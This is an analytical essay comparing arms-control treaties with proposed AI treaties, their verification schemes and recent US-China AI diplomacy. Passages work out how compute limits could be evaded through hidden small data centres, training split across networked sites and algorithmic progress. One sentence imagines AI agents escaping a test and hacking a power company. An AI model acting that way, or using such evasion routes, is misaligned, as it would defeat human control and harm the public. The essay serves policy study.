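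Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so members gave up little by complying or by refusing to trade with outsiders. That made the trade bans believable. Barrett thought it would be hard to make such bans believable in climate treaties. Refusing to trade in chips with a large economy would cost members much more.

### Germ weapons and chemical weapons

The best evidence for the claim that rivals cheat is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 after 22 states, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, ratified it. It bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

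The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not send anyone to check. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

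The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty and without waiting for the Soviet Union. Soviet cheating endangered the whole world, but it didn't let Moscow overpower the United States, which still had nuclear weapons. The United States could give up biological weapons unilaterally because they weren't decisive. This precedent is therefore little comfort to someone who thinks advanced AI will be decisive.

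Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes, while inspectors watched. Most of these stocks had belonged to Russia and the United States.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any 65 countries had ratified it, which put pressure on the United States to join. After the 65th ratification, the convention was due to take effect in April 1997 with or without the United States. American chemical companies would then have faced its restrictions on trade with non-members, so they lobbied the Senate to approve it. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. If the convention had required US ratification, as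 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does, the senators who opposed it could have kept it from taking effect in any country by withholding approval.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but UN and OPCW investigators later found it responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

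Inspections do not explain the whole difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions, because chemical weapons are also easier to inspect. An army needs them by the tonne, whereas a dangerous germ can grow from a single flask in a laboratory that also makes vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats. AI resembles both kinds of weapon in some ways, since large data centres are hard to hide but new training methods can fit on a memory stick.

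### Washington and Moscow, and then Beijing

The two superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals for decades while distrusting each other. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of agreements between them for the large cuts in both stockpiles since the Cold War. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen by more than 80% from its peak, according to an advocacy group quoted in ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026). China, Britain and France had nuclear weapons throughout and accepted none of these limits.

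Washington and Moscow each violated arms control treaties or were accused of doing so, but this didn't always end the treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States protested but kept to the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the station down. The United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that a 1987 treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Neither the radar station nor the disputed missile gave Moscow a decisive advantage, because each side still had more than enough warheads to retaliate.

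The last of these agreements, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for on-site inspections (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). The two countries extended it in 2021, but President Putin "suspended" Russia's participation in early 2023 (FAS, *The Aftermath*). It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in decades (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*).

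Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump rejected the offer and said he wanted talks that included China, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). An American official told a disarmament conference that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate", RFE/RL (2026) reported. The Kremlin says it can't ignore the British and French arsenals. The treaty had worked for years with only two members, but it lapsed without a replacement partly because each side now wanted more countries included.

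The United States has good reason to worry about China's growing arsenal, though it remains much smaller than America's and Russia's. But refusing a one-year extension removed the limits on Russia's weapons without limiting China's. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. A declaration of that kind doesn't restrict any warheads.

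### The treaties compared

| Treaty | Who had to join | How others check | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Three named states and any 40 others | IAEA inspections of non-nuclear members | Referral to the Security Council; supply limits on outsiders | Nine nuclear-armed states; one member withdrew |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | Global monitoring now; on-site inspections only once in force | At worst, referral to the UN | Never in force, but very few tests |
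| Ozone | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | Members' own data, and scientists' measurements of the air | Trade bans against non-members | Every UN member joined; ozone layer recovering |
| Biological weapons | 22 states, including three named | No inspections | Complaint to the Security Council | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Any 65 states | OPCW inspections | Loss of members' rights; referral to the UN; trade limits on outsiders | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
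| New START | The United States and Russia | On-site inspections, exchanges of data, satellites | The other side can stop complying | Arsenals capped for years; expired in 2026 |

Six treaties are too few to show which clause produced which result, since they differ in many other ways. The ozone treaty, for example, had trade bans, a fund and cheap substitutes, and nobody can test how it would have fared without one of them. The list also leaves out negotiations that failed. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and an arms race followed.

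Governments also tend to sign treaties that require little more than they already planned to do, so a good record of compliance may partly reflect modest demands. And the record includes only detected cheating. The world learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors and a change of government, and inspectors can't count on either.

Most importantly for AI, none of these treaties made the strongest countries give up a technology they believed would decide who dominated the world. The five original nuclear powers, for example, kept their bombs under the NPT. These treaties show that partial membership can be useful, but in none of them did the great powers jointly agree not to develop a weapon that they all wanted and none yet had.

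## How proposed AI treaties deal with countries that refuse

Members of past treaties mostly left determined holdouts alone or made trade harder for them. That may not be enough for advanced AI if a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. Some proposals would therefore give members far more power over outsiders than those treaties did, even the power to disrupt their AI projects. These proposals offer much less of a solution if China or the United States refuses to join.

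### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed proposal in November 2025, as a draft text with commentary on its articles. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body would track chips and review training runs, and either government could veto its decisions. The head of that body could change the agreement's limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could later admit some of them as council members.

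The drafters think no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, so the embargoes and sanctions in their text are meant for other countries. If China refuses, there is no treaty to enforce. This should reassure Americans who would accept a treaty only if China does too, since it would never bind the United States while leaving China free. But it leaves the hardest problem, getting China to sign, to diplomacy.

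Scher and colleagues expect both governments to want a halt once they understand the danger. They admit that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, so they suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency measures, and working up to the full agreement.

China might also join and cheat. Under Article III of the draft, the council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another member finds suspicious. The council decides these by consensus, so Article III on its own would let China block an inspection of a Chinese site, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. But governments would still have their own intelligence agencies, and an American president who learned of a secret Chinese project could stop complying without asking the council. The drafters foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a hidden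 project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### The price of membership

Members would have to accept close supervision even of permitted work. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre. The developer would have to show them all its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. The draft also sets a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. Without that rule, developers could keep improving the largest models of 2025.

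The halt could last for decades. One possible condition for lifting it is years of successful research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They also expect lost benefits from better AI, costs to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of secrets and some risk of authoritarian abuse. The best existing American models wouldn't lose their advantage immediately, but American companies could no longer use their lead to build better ones. Applying the same limit to every country would therefore set the United States back the most, even though it is one of the two countries the treaty needs.

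The drafters reply that a lead in AI is worth little if the race ends in extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. An official who puts the chance at 0.1% would probably refuse to give up a lead, however good the inspections were.

### What would happen to a holdout

Under Article I, only members could own or operate AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would first use export controls to cut off a non-member's foreign supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. If the country continued its AI work, they could use diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and then any other available means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" that work. Members would promise to help with reasonable measures against non-members, or at least not to obstruct them.

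The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also restricts sales to countries that haven't joined. India and Pakistan still built nuclear weapons, and the world has tolerated that. Scher and colleagues don't think it could tolerate even one country outside an AI treaty building superintelligence, which they consider as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons.

The draft is stricter with non-members than the ozone treaty was. A non-member that obeyed the ozone limits could escape the trade bans, but this draft denies non-members the relevant chips regardless of how they plan to use them. It also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the rule could apply to a hospital group in a non-member country that trained an oversized model for diagnosis. Members would not have to prove what a foreign laboratory was planning, but they would treat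 some harmless projects as threats.

Taiwan needs special treatment, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is disputed. The commentary suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors without formally joining. Taiwan already does this with its nuclear facilities, although it doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft's commentary mentions benefits for countries that join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with no AI industry would have little reason to refuse these. A country with a large stock of chips would be harder to persuade, and an embargo would take years to have much effect because it would not remove the chips already there. Scher and colleagues recognise that such a country might build something dangerous before others could react. Scrapping existing chips and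 the industry that makes them could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but people would also lose today's AI services. The drafters let the chips survive, which makes the treaty easier to accept but more dependent on quick, forceful action against a well-equipped country that breaks away.

### Could coercion start a war?

Sabotaging or bombing a holdout country's data centre could start a war that might be worse than the danger the attack was meant to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, a war would cause 20, and an attack has a 30% chance of starting a war. The attack then causes 6 units of harm on average, so it makes sense only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 6 percentage points. If the holdout has nuclear weapons and a war would cause 70 units of harm, the attack must lower that chance by more than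 21 points. Nobody can measure the chance that a particular training run will end in catastrophe, so leaders could easily make the wrong decision about whether to attack.

If the United States and China enforced the treaty together, a small country that refused to join could not rely on either for protection and would probably give in before anyone used force. Threatening force would be much less believable against Russia, or against the United States or China if the treaty broke down. Force can also make verification harder, as it did in Iran, where inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites. A coalition that bombed a data centre might destroy the chips it knew about and lose track of the rest.

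Miotti would have treaty members deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, and doesn't mention force. These measures could work well on most countries, because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. They would work least well on China, which is building its own chip industry and is the holdout that Americans worry about most. Miotti would also ban superintelligence in the United States immediately, so Americans would be restricted before any of this pressure took effect.

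He admits that the US government has little interest in such cooperation, but points out that people were just as doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may explain this at least as well as the non-proliferation treaty does.

### Stopping only when the danger is close

A treaty would be easier to sign if members had to give up little at first. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" on this principle. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), its founder, Otto Barten, and his co-authors Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin recommend a compute threshold above which developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, and development could continue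 unless the network ordered a pause because the risks had become unacceptable.

"Conditional" here means that the pause depends on the level of danger, whereas conditional supporters of a treaty care about what other countries do. The two ideas fit together fairly well. A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated could sign expecting that the pause would never come, and one that fears the danger would get its rival's promise in advance. Governments would also have better evidence by the time they had to give anything up.

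However, the leading developer would have to make that sacrifice when it was most tempted to break its promise, because it would be closer than ever to its goal when the institutes declared the danger too high. The declaration might also come too late. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early because developers can't reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once a model exists that can do great harm just by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more invasive checks.

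A capable country that refused to join would be a serious problem for the recommended treaty. No institute would audit that country, and members would stop at the point where it could overtake them. The treaty mainly oversees its members, so it would need something like the embargo in the Scher draft to deal with such a country.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain countries that don't sign a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project to protect themselves. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and could eventually bomb data centres. The three call this "mutual assured AI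 malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Threatening sabotage doesn't require governments to trust each other's promises. A government that expected sabotage would gain less from racing alone, so the threat works like the penalties that can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to compete in other ways.

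For threats to sabotage AI projects to work, rivals have to agree, at least roughly, on what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance through AI might look like the next model in a series, so one government could attack what another considers ordinary research. Sabotage also becomes harder if the other side spreads its work over many sites or keeps copies of its models. Only a few states have the means to carry out such a threat, so all other countries would depend on those states to judge the danger correctly.

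Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. Their case is strongest as a description of what governments might do anyway. If governments would attack a threatening project even without a treaty, an agreement that defined the forbidden activity and let inspectors check for it would make a mistaken attack less likely.

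### A ban at home first

The Sanders-Casar bill would bind American developers whether or not any other country acted. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would prohibit superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, generally defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-R1 falls below that threshold, which is ten times the ceiling in the Scher draft. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or release any not already released. The pause would end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

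*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a U.S. policy of preventing superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements. The summary lists no exception that would lift the ban or the pause if a rival kept building, and no specific penalty for a country that refused to negotiate.

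Sanders described the bill's aim as a ban "at home and around the world" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office's announcement of 3 September 2026. The bill's criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty" for companies. These penalties would apply only where American law does, so a laboratory in Shenzhen would not face them, though it might find chips harder to buy.

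The sponsors also changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. In the early summary, the term covered systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. In the later release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, it covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A narrower ban should be easier for other governments to copy.

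According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection has some merit. If a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States could lose its lead before it finished staffing a new department. Supporters could reply that the pause would stop several of the world's most advanced projects at once, and that American negotiators would have a better case abroad if their own companies had stopped. Whether a pause is worth risking the lead depends on how much one country's restraint reduces the danger.

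The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In March, Sanders had already introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. The bill would also have denied advanced chips to countries without protections of their own. This would have given governments that need American chips a reason to copy American rules, even if they never signed a treaty.

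British campaigners have a similar bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom and oblige the government to seek international agreement, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law. A British ban would also stop fewer leading projects than an American one, so it would be useful mostly as an example to other countries.

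### How inspectors could check

A treaty's inspectors would start with advanced chips. Few factories make them, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to its data centre. This would miss chips bought before the treaty, diverted by smugglers or made in a secret factory. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips too, by combining compulsory reporting with sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections. They think voluntary reporting would not be enough because some owners would refuse.

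Satellites can help find AI data centres. Miotti cites a project in which the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of a large one in the United Arab Emirates. He notes that the sites that train and run powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities.

A site that only just exceeded the Scher ceiling would be far smaller. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a hidden site used half of that capacity, it would need about 780 H100s to reach 10^24 operations in a month. At the price the drafters give, the chips would cost about $24 million. The whole site would draw roughly a megawatt, which a medium-sized factory could easily use, so a satellite would probably not identify it. If superintelligence would take many times more computing power than the ceiling allows, the low ceiling leaves a margin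 for failing to detect such sites.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine whether the chips are running a finished model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. Large training runs usually keep thousands of chips exchanging huge amounts of data for weeks, while a chatbot can serve its users from many smaller groups of chips. But in some newer kinds of training, a model learns by producing many answers, so for much of the time the chips do the same work as when serving users. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, with tamper-resistant devices in the chips taking over some of the work later.

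Finally, inspectors can interview researchers. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Interviews might reveal banned research that counting chips would miss, but they would work badly in a country that jails informers. Even the huge Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might talk.

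Each method is unreliable by itself, but a violator has to evade all of them. If four independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would succeed. That chance would be lower if the same precautions, such as building underground with a few loyal staff, defeated several methods at once.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to depend heavily on human inspectors at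 first.

### What better algorithms do to the limits

The Scher draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At half their full speed, they would take four years to perform 10^24 operations. Better training methods would make this limit less effective by reducing the number of operations needed for a given capability. The table assumes that this number keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite.

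| Years of further progress | Operations needed for the capability that takes 10^24 today | Time on 16 unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |

A state could also divide a forbidden run among many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and, if they worked together perfectly, could do the four-year job in about 15 days. This would be a violation, because the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, but inspectors would have to detect it. Slow connections between the sites would make the run much less efficient, a problem researchers are working on for commercial reasons.

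Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate in the draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Another such invention could weaken the limits with little warning, and a method that didn't need large numbers of chips could make chip monitoring nearly useless. If the draft's restriction on research failed and the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

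The restriction on research is the weakest part of the plan, because ideas don't require electricity or buildings. It could still slow progress a great deal if it kept laboratories from testing ideas on large clusters and publishing the results. If a treaty slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the protection that would have been lost in four years would take nearly eleven years to lose. Governments could also lower the limits as methods improved, but each cut would bring more harmless users under supervision.

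### Secrets and power

Under the Scher draft, Chinese inspectors could read an American company's training code and data, and American inspectors could read a Chinese company's. They couldn't take storage devices out of the building, but they could remember what they saw. The list of approved techniques would limit how much they learned, since code that uses only methods familiar to both governments contains fewer secrets. Private data and the data centre's weaknesses would remain sensitive.

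Baker and colleagues looked for ways for inspectors to check compliance without seeing secrets. For example, a device might confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without showing what the model had learned. Each government would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the device, which is one reason the technology needs more testing before a treaty can depend on it.

Some people worry more about how a treaty would be enforced than about the countries that refuse to join. A body that locates every large cluster of chips, approves training runs and keeps track of researchers could help a government suppress its critics or favour its own companies. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful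 technology in history. To reduce the risk of abuse, they propose giving the new authorities narrow powers, making their work transparent and putting several countries in charge of the controls.

Their comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come. "Several countries" would at first mean two, each with a veto. Brazil or India could join and open its data centres to inspection but would still have no vote on the limits. Seats for other countries, or a fixed renewal date, would make the agreement fairer, though each additional veto would make it harder to change the limits quickly when algorithms improved.

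The table matches the proposals to the four worries that people may have in mind when they insist that every country must comply.

| Proposal | Effectiveness: will it stop the danger if someone refuses? | Security: could a rival overpower us? | Fairness: who bears the burden? | Trust: what if a member cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Yes against most countries, through embargoes, sanctions and possibly force; no treaty without the US and China | The same limits bind China, but existing chips allow a quick breakout | The leader gives up most; other members have no vote at first | Inspectors from both powers, and each side's own intelligence |
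| Miotti's ban | Probably for countries that import chips; doubtful for China | The US bans superintelligence before its rivals agree to | Same ban for all members, but the US goes first | "Trust but verify", without detailed rules |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Only if the warning comes in time and no capable country stays out | Members can keep up with rivals until the pause, but not with a holdout after it | Same trigger for all members | Audits by a network of safety institutes |
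| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Partly, through the threat of sabotage; weak against scattered or hidden projects | Yes for states able to carry out the threat, at some risk of war | A few powerful states decide for everyone | No promises to break, but mistakes could be disastrous |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Stops American projects; relies on diplomacy and export controls for the rest | No stated exception if China keeps building | American developers bear the cost first | Federal oversight at home; checks abroad await an agreement |

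## How governments and AI companies make restraint conditional

A treaty on advanced AI would need the consent of the United States and China. In September 2026 President Trump cited competition with China when he rejected calls for a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry answered the same calls without saying whether China would slow down. Anthropic's promise to pause depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. Refusing a limit or halting a project has consequences, so such actions are better evidence of a government's or company's priorities than a poll answer is of a respondent's. But governments and companies can have several motives at once, and their officials address voters, investors and rivals at the same time, so their reasons are harder to establish than their actions.

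### Washington wants to stay ahead

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". He added that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. In a phone call broadcast to a conference audience that month, he said of the fear that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax." Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports him saying that people who attacked AI were playing into the hands of those who didn't want it to happen, possibly including China.

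By November Trump sounded more flexible. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. When the interviewer asked whether competition with China justified accepting the risks, Trump answered that Beijing would develop the technology anyway, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

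Trump also claimed that China had no guardrails at all. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, the interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump replied that whatever President Xi says there is law. Trump's claim is wrong about China's domestic rules. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg describes strict state control of AI there, much of it under the national cybersecurity law. It would have been more accurate to say that China has not agreed to limit how fast its developers improve their models.

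After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Fox News that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

Conditional supporters would accept limits if China accepted them too, which China could do, but Trump would accept limits if the United States stayed in first place. China can't be expected to sign a treaty on Trump's terms, and if Xi set the same condition, no treaty could satisfy both of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, expressed a similar view in May. He said he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official who reasoned the same way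 would wait to negotiate until China was ahead.

The administration also opposes international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) reports this statement in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and adds that the United States has asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios's objection leaves some room for a deal between two governments, but not for a world agency.

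### Beijing wants governance, and hasn't said what it would give up

On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He did not mention the pace of development or rule out a slowdown in these remarks. News reports, including NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, nevertheless often describe China's answer as a refusal to slow down.

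Guo was also responding to an essay in which Amodei asked for more than a slowdown. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo may have been rejecting the chip restrictions, the slowdown or both.

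Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the same reporters that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would consist of if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei conceded that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. But together his proposals would have China slow down, stay behind and go without the best chips, and it is hard to see what China would gain except a lower risk of catastrophe. That might be enough for a government that thought catastrophe likely, but Chinese leaders have given little sign that they think so.

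Chinese leaders have expressed concern about control of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Xi has also called for a global framework for governing AI, aimed at developing countries, while promoting China as a pioneer of open-source models, which anyone can download.

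A government could do everything on this list and still train ever larger models. Vesti.bg reports that Chinese leaders treat security rules at home and competition abroad as entirely separate, and that they remain reluctant to accept outside limits on development. They therefore commit to about as little by endorsing "governance" as Trump does by accepting "guardrails".

On 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Guo's and Xi's published remarks neither confirm nor contradict his claim about China.

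### What the two governments have agreed

On the same day that Trump publicly rejected guardrails, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that his officials were discussing them with China. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington.

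The White House published the results late on 25 September. The two countries would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that American officials haven't explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

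A channel of this kind would not stop a company from training its next model, but it could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack.

Bessent announced that the Shenzhen talks had produced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement released afterward includes it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control in general and doesn't mention military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to people. Bessent described a broader agreement, but he didn't say whether a commander could approve a whole operation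 at once or had to approve each strike.

Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Without checks, a side could cheat to make decisions faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. An American general who suspected that Chinese machines were acting without human control would be tempted to let American machines do the same.

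Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. US chip policy supported his first claim. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

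By early December the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and, according to one of them, to keep people involved in military decisions. None of this limits the development of advanced AI. They may have started with subjects on which neither had to concede anything, which is a sensible way to begin a negotiation but also what they would do if they never intended to go further.

### Companies that would slow down if they could stay ahead

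Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it made that pledge depend on its lead over competitors. The company has a serious argument for the change, since stopping alone may make the world little safer if a competitor is about to build the same system. But only one company can be well ahead of all the others. If every developer adopted the same condition and none had a clear lead, none would pause, even if all of them thought the danger had arrived. A promise to pause if the others do would work better, because close competitors could all meet that condition at once.

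AI company employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Amodei's essay followed in September. NDTV Profit reports that he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and international cooperation. He wanted AI development to continue at a pace that safety work could match. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed with him.

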